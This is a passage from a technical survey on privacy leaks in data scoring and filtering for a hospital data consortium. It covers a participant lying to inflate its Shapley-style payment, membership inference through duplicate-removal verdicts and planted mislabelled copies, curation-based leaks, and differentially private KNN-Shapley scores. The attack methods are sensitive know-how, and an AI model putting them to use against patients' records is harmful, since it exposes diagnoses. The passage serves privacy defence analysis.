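Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested the scores on skin, tissue and brain images and on CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of CIFAR. They compared the rankings with those from an approximation of the Shapley value that needs access to individual updates. In the table, 1 means the two rankings have the same order, 0 means they are unrelated, and each range covers the four datasets.

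| Participants | Leave-one-out | Everybody-Else |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.74 to 0.93 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.55 to 0.82 | 0.89 to 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.53 to 0.75 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| 15 | 0.43 to 0.68 | 0.84 to 0.87 |

Fair-Private did about as well as Everybody-Else. With nine participants, Everybody-Else also agreed more closely with the exact Shapley value (0.84 to 0.97) than leave-one-out did (0.48 to 0.75). In another test, nine participants had different amounts of label noise, and weighting their updates by score produced a better model than weighting them equally.

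A good ranking doesn't guarantee a fair payment, though. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues give an example with three participants, in which A adds nothing to the model, B adds 1 and C adds 2. The last row below shows the result if A falsely claims that its update alone is worth 3 and that the others' updates are worth nothing without it.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real contribution | 0 | 1 | 2 |
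| Everybody-Else, honest reports | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Everybody-Else, A lies | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Even with honest reports, A receives a quarter of the total for contributing nothing. The researchers accept this in order to prevent self-evaluation, but the problem grows with the size of the group. If the contributions of 20 hospitals simply added up, a hospital that contributed nothing would receive 99.7% of an equal share. The experiments don't show this effect because the researchers subtracted the lowest score from all the others before comparing sizes.

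A doubles its score by lying. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues prove that no participant's report counts toward its own score before rescaling, and they acknowledge that a participant can lower everyone else's scores. But rescaling divides a fixed total among the participants, so lowering the others' scores raises the liar's share. In a test with six participants, each one's report accounted for between 13% and 31% of another's score.

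The researchers suggest looking for abnormal reports or replacing the sum with a median, which one extreme value affects less. They assume that participants don't collude. A company with several hospitals in the consortium could violate that assumption, and several false reports could move the median.

### When only the final model leaves the enclave

An enclave would remove the need for self-reporting, because the attested program could calculate every score from the real data. It would also hide the validation records and the other hospitals' contributions, which the attacks by Pejó and colleagues depended on. A hospital could still affect the scores through the data it submits, but only without that information. The enclave wouldn't correct flaws in the scoring method. Under Everybody-Else, for example, a hospital that contributed nothing would still receive nearly an equal share.

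Quality inference and the method of Kerkouche and colleagues both compare models from many rounds with different participants. If the enclave releases only the final model, the attacker has no other models to compare it with, and has only one total for 20 unknown contributions.

This protection weakens if the consortium releases updated versions of the model. If it retrains every quarter and announces which hospitals have joined, each release works like a round of federated learning, and a fall in accuracy after one hospital joins would cast suspicion on its data. A few releases wouldn't be enough to rank the hospitals reliably, because training varies by chance and other hospitals' data changes too. The rejection-rate calculation doesn't need a model, so it would work just as well against an enclave that published its totals.

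A hostile hospital may also be able to tell from the final model whether the filter accepted its data. This part of the federated evidence carries over most directly, although McGaughey and colleagues studied an attacker who saw a new model after every round. With a single release, the hospital learns the verdict only after training has ended, too late to change what it submitted. It could still use the verdict in the next training run if the filter stayed the same. The platelet search described earlier needed ten verdicts, and each value tested depended on the previous verdict. With one new model a year, the same search would take ten years, unless the hospital could test several values at once and work out from the model which had passed.

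## Duplicate removal and data selection as tests of membership

A patient may attend several hospitals, and each hospital may contribute the same scan. A filter should remove such duplicates, because a model memorises a repeated record much more readily than one that appears once. But a contributor who receives the verdict "duplicate" learns from it alone that the record was already in the pool.

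Suppose the pool contains only scans of patients with a certain disease. A hostile hospital submits a chest scan of a former patient who has moved away. If the verdict is "duplicate", another hospital has contributed the same scan, so the hostile hospital learns that the patient has the disease without having to search for a cut-off or build a copy of the filter.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, measured how reliable such a test is. They used Blacklight, the monitor described earlier that compares new queries with those from all accounts. After the system had processed 1,000 images as ordinary users' queries, an attacker submitted those images and 1,000 others. Blacklight rejected all of the earlier images and none of the others, so the attacker could tell the two sets apart without error.

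This is a problem for a consortium that watches for runs of similar submissions. If the monitor compares submissions across all 20 hospitals, its rejections reveal what other hospitals have sent. Comparing each hospital's submissions only with that hospital's own avoids this leak, but two hospitals working together can then divide a search between them.

Duplicate verdicts can also reveal a missing fact. Suppose the hospital knows a patient's whole record except for one test result, which is either positive or negative. It submits both versions, and the one marked as a duplicate contains the real result. Zhang, Mao and colleagues address a similar attack on stored files in *Towards Thwarting Template Side-Channel Attacks in Secure Cloud Deduplications*. Each unknown field multiplies the number of guesses, so three fields with 20 possible values each would take up to 8,000 submissions.

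The attacker needs far fewer guesses if the filter matches fragments instead of whole records. Debenedetti and colleagues simulated a filter that stopped a language model from producing any passage of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) from its training data. They added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to the filter's list, though the model had never seen them. By testing one token at a time, they recovered about 90% of the keys, using an average of about 340,000 queries. A filter that compares whole records prevents this because a partly correct guess gets the same answer as a wrong one.

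### Random thresholds in cloud storage

Cloud storage companies faced this problem much earlier. In *Proofs of Ownership in Remote Storage Systems*, Halevi, Harnik and colleagues (2011) explain that some services look for duplicates before a user uploads a file. The user's software sends a short fingerprint of the file and skips the upload if the server already has a copy. This saves storage and bandwidth, but the skipped upload also shows that somebody has stored the file. Halevi and colleagues found that the fingerprint could be enough to gain access to another user's file.

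Harnik, Pinkas and Shulman-Peleg had drawn attention to the privacy risk a year earlier in *Side Channels in Cloud Services* (2010), and argued that simple mechanisms could greatly reduce it. In their best-known defence, the server secretly picks a random threshold for each file, say between 2 and 20, and tells users to skip the upload only after that many copies have been uploaded.

An attacker can upload the same file repeatedly and note which upload the server first skips. If nobody else has stored the file, the first skip comes on any upload from the 2nd to the 20th, with a probability of 1/19 for each. If one other person has stored it, the range is the 1st to the 19th. A skip on the 1st upload therefore shows that the file was already there, and a first skip on the 20th shows that it wasn't. Any result in between is equally likely in both cases and reveals nothing.

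The defence therefore fails with probability 1/19, or about 5.3%. In differential privacy terms, it has an ε of zero but a δ of 0.053 for a file with one owner, which is large for medical records. A hostile hospital with a list of 1,000 patients who are in the pool could expect to identify about 53 of them with certainty, using one submission each. Raising the upper limit to 200 would reduce this to about five, but a storage company would save very little, because few files have that many owners.

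Armknecht, Boyd and colleagues formalised the trade-off between leakage and efficiency in *Side channels in deduplication* (2016). Pooranian, Chen and colleagues (*RARE*) and later Yu (*Counteracting Side Channels in Cross-user Client-side Deduplicated Cloud Storage*, 2023) proposed randomising the server's answers. Debenedetti and colleagues suggested a random threshold for monitors like Blacklight, but didn't test one.

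An enclave can delete a duplicate record without telling anybody, because it receives the whole record anyway. A storage company must tell users about duplicates, since it saves bandwidth only if they don't upload the file. The enclave can also safely tell a hospital that it has sent the same record twice, because that verdict depends only on the hospital's own submissions.

### Silent removal and the trained model

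An attacker can sometimes detect duplicate removal even when the filter doesn't report it, because the removal changes the trained model. In the main experiment by Debenedetti and colleagues, the attacker submits a copy of a target image with a wrong label. If the target isn't in the pool, the copy stays in the training data and the model learns the wrong label. If the target is there, a filter that deletes every copy of a duplicated image removes both, so the model isn't trained on the wrong label. After training, the attacker measures the model's confidence in that label to infer whether the target was in the pool.

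This works much better than ordinary membership inference. A model may classify an image correctly because it trained on that image or because it trained on similar ones. It would rarely confidently give the attacker's wrong label unless it had learned from the attacker's mislabeled copy.

Debenedetti and colleagues picked 250 target images at random from CIFAR-10. Each training set contained a random half of CIFAR-10 and the attacker's copies. The attacker compared each model with practice models, as Carlini and colleagues do, to decide whether it had learned from those copies. The table gives the share of members that each attack found.

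| Treatment of duplicates | Attack | At a false-positive rate of 0.1% | At a false-positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | Carlini and colleagues' method | 6.2% | 2.6% |
| None removed | Older attack with eight mislabelled copies | 30.5% | 6.3% |
| Every copy removed | One mislabelled copy | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| One exact copy kept | One mislabelled copy | 45.6% | 40.9% |
| One near-copy kept | Eight altered, mislabelled images | 96.0% | 90.4% |

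If the filter keeps one copy of each duplicate, a single mislabelled copy works less well, because the filter keeps the attacker's version half the time. The last row shows how the attacker can overcome this when the filter also removes near-copies. This filter treated two images as duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.9 (identical images score 1). The attacker made eight images with a similarity of about 0.9 to the target but only about 0.81 to one another. If the target is absent, none of the eight count as duplicates and the filter keeps them all. If the target is present, all eight match it and the filter keeps only one image from the group.

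The attacker doesn't need to know the filter's exact threshold. When the attacker's guess was off by 2%, the filter still kept most of the eight images if the target was absent, so Debenedetti and colleagues rule out randomising the threshold as a defence. An attacker who doesn't know how the filter treats duplicates can use one mislabelled copy instead.

These results date from 2023 and come from small image classifiers. In the consortium, a hostile hospital would need a copy of the same scan, and the mislabelled version would have to pass the other checks. The hospital would also need the final model's confidence in each answer and enough similar data to train practice models. A hospital that shares patients with others could meet most of these conditions for some scans. The conditions would be harder to meet for blood tests, because two hospitals seldom measure exactly the same values.

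Filters against poison can leak in the same way. Activation clustering, one such filter, groups training images that a preliminary model represents similarly and uses a group's size to decide whether it is suspicious. In a test with a threshold of 11, the attacker added 10 copies of a target, so the target, if present, would bring the group to 11. A group of 10 always meant that the target was absent. But other images sometimes joined the group, so only 70% of the attacker's claims that a target was present were right.

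Another defence, FoolsGold, protects federated learning by giving less weight to participants whose updates look alike. The attacker joined with data resembling a particular participant's and watched whether the shared model learned from the attacker's data. With five ordinary participants, the attacker could tell with 85% accuracy whether the target was taking part, compared with 67.5% for an attacker who ignored the defence. In a medical consortium, this could reveal that another hospital treats a certain kind of patient.

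Duplicate removal can even undo the protection of differentially private training. Debenedetti and colleagues created 256 near-copies of one target record, so adding or removing the target changed how many copies the filter deleted. They then trained with a method that guarantees a given epsilon for each record it receives. The method added enough noise to hide one record but not a difference of hundreds. When the calculated epsilon was 1, the real value was at least 7.5, and when it was 3, the real value was at least 22. A consortium therefore has to calculate epsilon for the filter and the training together.

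Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates. Repeated records are a serious privacy risk even without an attacker, and the privacy guarantee of differentially private training weakens exponentially with the number of copies. Keeping one copy seems better than deleting every copy, though it would hardly slow an attacker who can send several altered copies.

### Hidden records that select other data

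Hidden records can leak even if no model trains on them. Companies often improve a model by choosing the most useful examples from a large public collection, and they may use private records to choose them. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany et al., 2026) tested whether the selection reveals whose records are in the private set.

Wahdany and colleagues used a public collection of 12.8 million captioned images. For the private set, they used six standard image collections, including medical and satellite images. The attacker knows the whole public collection, the selection method and a list of candidate records, and wants to know which candidates are in the private set. The study considered attackers who see the score of every public image, only which images the system selected, or only the model trained on the selected images.

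This resembles a filter that compares other hospitals' submissions with a small set of records from trusted hospitals. The trusted records correspond to the private set, and the submissions correspond to the public images.

One selection method gives each public image the similarity of its nearest neighbour in the private set:

s(x) = max over t of similarity(x, t),

where x is the public image and t runs through the private records. Suppose a public image has a score of 0.83, and the attacker calculates its similarity to three candidates as 0.83, 0.61 and 0.90. The first candidate is almost certainly in the private set, because its similarity matches the score. The third can't be, because the score would then have been at least 0.90. The second could be either.

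The attacker repeats this for every public image and counts the evidence for and against each candidate. Wahdany and colleagues found that the attack did as well as an ideal one that extracted all the information in the scores. With 1,000 private records from CIFAR-10, an attack on the scores found 98.4% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

A private record that is never the nearest neighbour of any public image has no effect on the scores, so an attacker can't detect it from them. Such records made up 98.28% of the records in PatchCamelyon, a collection of tissue images, but only 34.16% of those in STL-10, a collection of photographs. The attacks worked least well where this share was highest.

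An attacker who sees only which images the system selected can identify the private records that affect the selection. The attacker guesses the contents of the private set, runs the selection method on that guess and compares the result with the real selection. If the guess leads to more selected images near a candidate than the real selection contains, that candidate probably isn't in the private set. The attacker adjusts the guess and repeats this about ten times. Wahdany and colleagues report that this recovered every private record with any influence on the selection, so replacing the scores with yes-or-no answers barely protected those records.

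Removing the most exposed records didn't help either. In one test with 5,000 private records, the most vulnerable 5% had determined the scores of 31.1% of the public images. Without them, other private records became the nearest neighbours of those images, and more than 80% of the private records became more vulnerable. A consortium that tried to protect its most unusual patients by removing their records might expose other patients instead.

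### Averages, and two results that seem to conflict

The other selection method, TRAK, uses gradients. A record's gradient describes how training on it would change each of a model's internal numbers. TRAK measures how well a public image's gradient agrees with the average gradient of the private records, which indicates how much that image would help the model with such records. In simplified form, the score is

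s(x) = (1/n) Σ Φ(x)·G(t),

where Φ(x) is derived from the public image's gradient, G(t) is the gradient of private record t, and n is the number of private records. With 1,000 records, each contributes only a thousandth of the total weight.

Wahdany and colleagues' results for TRAK appear to conflict. In their main comparison, attacks on the scores did little better than guessing. In their noise tests, before they added any noise, an attack on the scores found 100% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%. In a third experiment, the attack had an AUC of about 0.94. The AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

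The size of the private set probably explains the first two results. The noise tests used an attack adapted from Carlini and colleagues. It runs the selection method on 256 random sets of candidates, finds the one public image whose score depends most on whether the target is present, and uses only that score. As the size n of the private set grows, the target's effect on the score shrinks as 1/n, while the variation caused by the other records shrinks only as 1/√n. This makes the target easy to detect among 1,000 records and much harder in a large set. The near-random results seem to come from this attack and others that did no better. Wahdany and colleagues don't state how large the private sets were in that comparison, but they report that TRAK leaks less as the set grows.

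The third result comes from a different method, least squares, which uses all the scores at once. Each score is an equation whose unknowns are the candidates' weights in the average, similar to those Kerkouche and colleagues solve for hospitals in federated learning. The attacker finds the weights that best fit the equations, and candidates with high weights are probably members. This attack achieved its AUC of about 0.94 with 25,000 private records. Averaging may therefore hide a record in any single score without hiding it from somebody who combines millions of scores.

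Even millions of scores contain limited information, because they all depend on the same average gradient. In these experiments, that gradient consisted of 32,768 numbers, so the scores can't give more than 32,768 independent equations. Wahdany and colleagues also tried averaging the private image descriptions that the nearest-neighbour method uses, which contain only 768 numbers each. With 1,000 private records and no noise, the attack found 1.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, where guessing would find 1%. A filter that compares submissions with a short average seems much safer than one that uses nearest neighbours, though an attacker who knows all but one of the records could still work out the last one.

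### When the attacker sees only the final model

The last attacker sees neither the scores nor the selected images, but can add a few images to the public collection. It chooses an image that closely resembles one candidate and no others, and gives it an unrelated caption, such as "ratatouille". The system should select the image only if that candidate is in the private set. If the finished model associates similar images with ratatouille, the attacker concludes that the candidate is a member. TRAK gives low scores to images with wrong captions, so in that case the attacker keeps the correct caption and adds "and ratatouille" to the end.

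With the nearest-neighbour method and 100 private satellite images, the attack found up to 21.4% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%. TRAK was even more vulnerable when the private set was small, but the attack quickly became less effective as the set grew.

Training a new model for every test would have taken too much computation, so Wahdany and colleagues assumed in the main tests that the attacker could tell which planted images the system had selected. They checked separately that five planted images left a detectable trace in a model trained on as many as a million images. The main results somewhat overstate what an attacker who sees only the model could learn. They are still very relevant to the consortium, because a hospital that receives an accept-or-reject verdict on a crafted submission has the information that the tests assumed.

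A hospital would see far fewer verdicts than the attacker who sees the whole selection. One verdict for each of its 5,000 records would give it about 0.04% as many verdicts as there were public images. The verdicts on most of its ordinary records would reveal nothing about a particular patient. But the hospital could craft its submissions, and the results with planted images show that this makes a small number of verdicts much more useful. The attacker in that test used at most one planted image for each candidate.

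The hospital would still need the candidate's record, or something very close to it. Wahdany and colleagues' attacker has the records of all the candidates from which the real private set is drawn. A hospital has such records only for patients it has treated. It also can't see the other hospitals' submissions, whereas the attacker knows the whole public collection and can estimate how a planted image will rank in it.

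An accept-or-reject verdict gives little privacy protection if the filter uses nearest neighbours, because one well-chosen submission can test whether a particular person's data is in the hidden set. It gives more if the filter uses an average over many people, because the least-squares attack needs precise scores and one person's data rarely changes the verdict.

### Adding noise to the selection

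Wahdany and colleagues also made differentially private versions of both methods. For the nearest-neighbour method, they add random noise to a public image's similarity to each private record and take the highest result. For TRAK, they limit the size of each private record's gradient and add noise to the average. The table shows the share of members that an attack on the scores found at a false-positive rate of 1%, with 1,000 private records and a δ of 0.00001.

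| Epsilon | Nearest neighbour | TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 98.4% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 100% |
| 100 | 5.4% | 33.2% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.7% |

At an epsilon of 10, both attacks are close to guessing, although the formal guarantee still allows one record to change a probability by a factor of about 22,000. The attacker practised on scores without noise and might do better by including noise in the practice runs, so the figures for epsilons of 100 and 10 may be too low.

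For the nearest-neighbour method, the system adds fresh noise for each of the 12.8 million public images. The epsilon in the table covers only one score, and Wahdany and colleagues don't calculate the total. TRAK avoids this problem by adding noise to the average once and calculating all the scores from that noisy average, so one epsilon covers any number of scores. A consortium could do the same by adding noise to its reference average before filtering starts, though it would have to use more of its privacy budget each time it updated that average.

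Noise can also make a selection method useless. Under Wahdany and colleagues' formula for the nearest-neighbour method, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.97 at an epsilon of 10. Similarities range only from −1 to 1, and the system picks the highest of 1,000 noisy values, so it would mostly pick whichever value had the largest noise added. At an epsilon of 100, the standard deviation is about 0.1, which would still hide many useful differences between similarities. Wahdany and colleagues don't report how well the noisy methods select data, and they leave a thorough study of the trade-off between privacy and usefulness to future work.

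### How realistic membership inference is

Some researchers doubt that membership inference is a serious threat in practice. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, examined 13 well-known attacks on trained classifiers, which researchers had tested on various datasets in 61 combinations. They argue that an attack is a real threat only if it meets five conditions:

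- The data must allow a meaningful disclosure of something sensitive.
- The model must not be overfitted, which they define as being more than 10 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data.
- The model's accuracy must be within 5% of the best available, so that somebody might actually use it.
- At least 95% of the people that the attack names as members must really be members, assuming that only 10% of the candidates are.
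- The attack must not cost too much computing power.

No attack met all the conditions. Of the 37 combinations that could be checked for overfitting, only ten used a model that passed. Only 16 of the 61 combinations met the condition on reliability. Eight of the 13 attacks needed too much computation by the reviewers' standard, including the one by Carlini and colleagues, which needs between 32 and 256 practice models. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that researchers overestimate the risk and that defences such as differential privacy often reduce accuracy by more than their benefits justify. They point out that in healthcare even a 1% loss of performance can have serious consequences, particularly in diagnosing rare diseases.

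Their review doesn't cover verdicts, and several of the conditions don't apply to them. A hospital that is told "duplicate" learns the answer at once from one submission, without needing an overfitted model or any practice models. The review applies better to the attack on silent duplicate removal, which depends on a trained model. That attack also needs practice models, which would probably make it impractical by the same standard.

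The condition on reliability applies to any attack. The next table shows the share of people named as members who really are members, calculated with the reviewers' formula for cases where 10% or 1% of the candidates are in the hidden set.

| Attack | Members found | False-positive rate | Correct if 10% are members | Correct if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent removal of every copy | 98.0% | 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
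| Nearest-neighbour scores | 98.4% | 1% | 91.6% | 49.8% |
| Nearest neighbour, final model | 21.4% | 1% | 70.4% | 17.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour scores, epsilon of 100 | 5.4% | 1% | 37.6% | 5.2% |

Only the attack on duplicate removal meets the 95% standard. The others might meet it with a stricter cut-off that identifies fewer people, since some scores match one candidate almost exactly. However, Wahdany and colleagues found that the results varied widely at very low false-positive rates.

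A hostile hospital may also start with better odds than 10%. If it referred a patient to a specialist centre in the consortium, it may already think the patient is more likely than not to be in the pool. An attack with a high rate of false alarms across the whole population can be quite reliable on a short list of such patients, though the hospital would then learn less that it didn't already suspect.

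Jebreel and colleagues also make an argument that applies however good the attack is. If a dataset covers only part of a population, they say, finding that a person is in it can't establish an unknown attribute with certainty, because other people may share that person's known details. If it covers the whole population, membership is no secret. The argument is reasonable for a pool of ordinary hospital patients, where membership shows only that somebody once went to hospital.

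The argument is much weaker for a pool that contains only people with one disease, because membership itself reveals the diagnosis. Jebreel and colleagues recognise this, citing mental health studies and addiction treatment as examples. Their 95% standard is also meant to stop a person from plausibly denying the result, but an employer or insurer might act on a 70% suspicion without having to prove anything.

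The drawbacks of a defence matter as much as the size of the threat. The reviewers object mainly to noise that makes the model less accurate, but the consortium can stop the most reliable attack in this section without adding noise. It can delete duplicates between hospitals without reporting them, which has almost no disadvantage for the hospitals. It can also replace nearest neighbours with averages over many patients, although such a filter may miss poison that looks ordinary on average. Silent removal still leaves the trace in the trained model that Debenedetti and colleagues exploited, so a consortium that pools data from patients with a stigmatised disease would have a stronger case for accepting some loss of accuracy.

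## Quality scores computed from other people's data

A hospital can't tell from an accept-or-reject verdict on a batch which of its records are wrong. With a quality score for each record, staff could recheck the lowest-scoring ones. The scores could also be used to set payments. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Mayo Clinic's data platform, where patients submit parts of their medical records and companies pay to use them. The platform has to work out what each patient's data is worth.

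A record's worth depends on everyone else's data. A record that resembles thousands of others adds little to a model, but the same record could be very useful in a pool that had nothing like it. Wang and colleagues regard this dependence as unavoidable, so a contributor who receives a score also learns something about other people's records.

### The Shapley value of a single record

The Shapley value, which some federated systems use to score whole participants, can also score single records. For a record z in a pool of N records, it is

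φ(z) = (1/N) Σₖ (1/Mₖ) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {z}) − v(S)],

where k runs from 1 to N, S runs through every set of k − 1 other records, and Mₖ is the number of such sets. The function v(S) measures how well a model trained on S performs on the validation set. The formula therefore averages the improvement that z brings, first over all sets of the same size and then over all sizes.

Even 30 records can form more than a billion sets, and each would need its own trained model. In *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019), Jia, Dao and colleagues avoided this training by valuing records for a simple model that needs none, the K-nearest-neighbour classifier. It predicts a patient's diagnosis from a vote among the K most similar records. For one validation patient, v(S) is the number of correct votes divided by K.

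To calculate the scores, sort the records by distance from the validation patient, with record 1 the nearest. Let mᵢ be 1 if record i has the same diagnosis as the validation patient and 0 if it doesn't. The scores, known as KNN-Shapley, are

φ_N = m_N / max(K, N),

φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + ((mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁)/K) · (min(K, i)/i).

The calculation starts with the farthest record and works inwards. With several validation patients, a record's total score is the sum of its scores for each. Sorting takes most of the computing time, so the time needed for N records grows only as N log N. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to 10 million records.

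KNN-Shapley also seems to be good at finding mistakes. Wang and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the records in nine datasets and measured the AUC (here, the chance that a random mislabelled record scores lower than a random correct one). KNN-Shapley had an AUC between 0.57 and 0.97. Shapley scores from retrained models had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and took over 1,000 times as long to calculate.

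### How one record changes another's score

Suppose K is 1 and the only validation patient is ill. A contributor holds two records. Record A is nearer and is labeled "ill". Record B is farther away and is mislabeled "healthy". The formula gives B a score of 0 and A a score of 0 + (1 − 0) · 1 = 1, so the contributor's total is 1.

Another party now adds record X, which is also labeled "ill" and is closer to the validation patient than A. A is now second closest, and its score is 0 + (1 − 0) · 1/2 = 0.5, because A improves the model only if it joins before X, which happens in half of the possible orders. B still scores 0, so the contributor's total has fallen from 1 to 0.5. Since its own data hasn't changed, the contributor can tell that somebody has added a record.

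The score doesn't fully identify X. A would also score 0.5 if X lay between A and B, or if X were closer than A but had the wrong label. If X had the right label but lay beyond B, A would score 5/6 and B would score −1/6. But a contributor who already has a particular patient's record in mind could calculate the scores that record would produce and check whether they match the actual scores.

A large pool doesn't necessarily make the change hard to detect. Suppose A is the nearest of 100,000 records, and half of the others share the validation patient's diagnosis, regardless of their distance. A's expected score is then about 0.5, and adding X lowers it to about 0.25. The scores for one validation patient add up to at most 1, so the average score in this pool is at most 0.00001, and adding X changes A's score by about 25,000 times that amount.

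Wang and Jia (2023) revised the method in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*. Their version divides by the number of votes cast when a set has fewer than K records, and it treats an empty set as a random guess. They found that it detected wrong labels better on most datasets, though Wang and colleagues describe the two versions as very similar in practice. The revision doesn't remove the leak. With two possible diagnoses, A's score in the first example would fall from 0.75 to about 0.33.

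### A membership test using a copy

Wang and colleagues turned this effect into a membership test. The attacker submits a copy of the target's record and checks the copy's score. If the target is already in the pool, each of the two identical records should be worth less than one would be alone.

To judge what counts as a low score, the attacker draws 32 practice pools from similar data. It calculates the copy's score in each pool with and without the target, then fits one bell curve to each group of scores. The attacker then calculates how likely the real score is under each curve and uses the ratio of the two likelihoods as evidence of whether the target is present. Carlini and colleagues' attack on trained models uses the same kind of comparison.

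The researchers tested this on nine two-class datasets, including credit-card fraud and speech sounds. In each test, 200 members formed the hidden pool, 200 records served as non-members, and another 400 were for the practice pools. They tried eight values of K from 1 to 15. The attack's AUC for telling members from non-members ranged from 0.502 to 0.765. It averaged about 0.58 over all 72 combinations of dataset and K, and only two combinations exceeded 0.7.

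This is a weak attack, and Wang and colleagues say they only meant to prove that scores can leak. They don't report how many members it finds at a low false-positive rate, the measure that Carlini and colleagues recommend. The attack also assumes that the attacker can calculate scores for any practice pool, which requires the validation records. A hospital in the consortium would have to use its own patients' records instead, which might make the attack less effective.

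However, the attacker used only one score. A hospital could get several by submitting several altered copies of its data, and hospitals could share their scores. Each score depends on the same hidden records in a slightly different way, so combining them narrows down what those records could be. If the hospitals also shared their data, fewer records would remain unknown. If 19 of the 20 hospitals cooperated, any part of the scores that their own data couldn't explain would come from the remaining hospital's records.

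### Why noise overwhelms KNN-Shapley

Differential privacy requires enough noise to hide the largest change that any one record could cause. For the original KNN-Shapley, Wang and colleagues prove that this change is 1/(K(K + 1)) for one validation patient. It is 0.5 when K = 1, the same as the fall in the first example, and about 0.033 when K = 5.

In a pool of 2,000 records, the average score for one validation patient is at most 0.0005, so with K = 5 one record can change another's score by at least 67 times the average. The noise has to be even larger. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the standard formula for Gaussian noise gives a standard deviation of about 0.14, nearly 300 times the average score.

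The researchers couldn't find an upper limit for the revised version, but they proved that, with two diagnoses, one record can change the score of a correctly labelled record by at least 0.25.

A common way to reduce the noise is to calculate each result from a small random sample of the pool, which usually leaves out any particular patient. This works poorly for KNN-Shapley because each record's score needs a separate calculation on the sample. With 1% samples, scoring took about 30 times as long.

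### Replacing the score with counts

Wang and colleagues addressed the problem by changing the classifier. In their threshold version, every record within a fixed distance of the validation patient votes. If there are none, the classifier guesses at random. Whether a record votes no longer depends on which other records are in the pool.

A record outside this distance scores 0. The score of a record inside it depends on the other records only through three counts: the size of the pool, the number of records within the distance, and the number of those with the validation patient's diagnosis. The first count actually cancels out, because a record that can't vote never affects the result. The formula then simplifies to

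φ(z) = (m − 1/c)/n + (Hₙ − 1) · (m/n − s/(n(n − 1))),

where n is the number of voters including z, s is the number of other voters with the validation patient's diagnosis, and c is the number of possible diagnoses. As before, m is 1 if z has the right diagnosis and 0 if it doesn't, and Hₙ stands for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. If z is the only voter, its score is just m − 1/c.

Suppose there are two possible diagnoses and nine other voters, seven of whom share the validation patient's diagnosis. A new record scores about 0.093 with the right label and −0.200 with the wrong one. If one of those seven leaves the pool, the correctly labeled record's score rises to 0.106.

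The threshold version therefore still leaks without added noise. The membership test achieved AUCs of 0.50 to 0.80 against it, so this version was no better for privacy than the original. The advantage of the threshold version is that adding or removing a patient changes each count by at most 1. The system can add noise to the counts and calculate the scores from the noisy counts. Anything calculated from a differentially private result, without using the data again, has the same guarantee.

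With an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.0001, the noise on each of the three counts has a standard deviation of about 7.5 for one validation patient. Wang and colleagues' main theorem gives a lower figure because it leaves out a factor of √2 that appears in the proof. With 1,000 validation patients, keeping the same total ε would raise the standard deviation to about 240, which would matter little if a typical validation patient had 5,000 voters but would make the count meaningless for a rare disease with 11.

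The system adds the noise once and computes every score from the same noisy counts, as the private form of TRAK does with its noisy average. Contributors therefore can't average the noise away by submitting many records or sharing their scores with each other, at least until the consortium updates the counts.

Wang and colleagues repeated the membership test on the noisy scores. The AUCs were scattered around 0.5, the value for random guessing, ranging from 0.43 to 0.58 at an epsilon of 0.5 and from 0.42 to 0.56 at an epsilon of 1.

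### Finding wrong labels with private scores

The noisy scores still helped to find wrong labels in most of the datasets. The table gives the AUC for the threshold version after the researchers mislabelled 10% of the records. The private versions calculated the counts from 1% samples.

| Dataset | No noise | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine two-class datasets | 0.572 to 0.960 | 0.567 to 0.953 | 0.567 to 0.952 | 0.566 to 0.947 |
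| MNIST (digits) | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.948 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.957 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.924 |
| AG News (news articles) | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.733 | 0.725 |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia entries) | 0.981 | 0.657 | 0.654 | 0.652 |

On the nine two-class datasets, the AUC fell by at most 0.055 even at an epsilon of 0.1. Adding noise directly to KNN-Shapley gave AUCs between 0.49 and 0.52 on all 13 datasets, the same as guessing. Sampling raised those AUCs considerably on the six datasets where the researchers tried it, but they stayed below the threshold version's.

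Wang and colleagues don't explain why the two text collections are an exception. Results on these collections barely changed between an epsilon of 0.1 and 1, so a somewhat larger privacy budget wouldn't have helped much. The sampling may be part of the problem, since it left only about 100 texts from which to count voters, and DBPedia has 14 classes.

Good results are possible at an epsilon of 0.1 because much of the information in the score comes from the submission and the validation set, which the noise doesn't hide. For a given validation patient, a record within the distance always has a positive score if its label matches the patient's and a negative score if it doesn't. The noisy counts change only the size of the score. A mislabelled record therefore tends to get negative scores from nearby validation patients, even if the counts are badly wrong.

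The scores can therefore also expose the validation patients. Suppose a hospital submits a record that is close enough to vote on only one of them. The sign of the record's score then reveals that patient's diagnosis. Wang and colleagues state that they don't consider the privacy of the validation set. In the consortium, that set contains real patients from a few trusted hospitals, so the private version would protect the patients in the training pool but not those in the validation set.

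Scores may also help detect wrong units, the mistake the hospitals most need to catch. In a related test, Wang and colleagues added strong noise to the measurements of 10% of the records. The private scores detected the noisy records less reliably, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.84 at an epsilon of 0.1. A record with an absurd blood value may lie too far from every validation patient to vote, and then it scores exactly 0. A hospital would notice a whole batch of zeros, but a real patient with a very unusual illness could receive the same score.

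### Scores for the owner and scores for everyone

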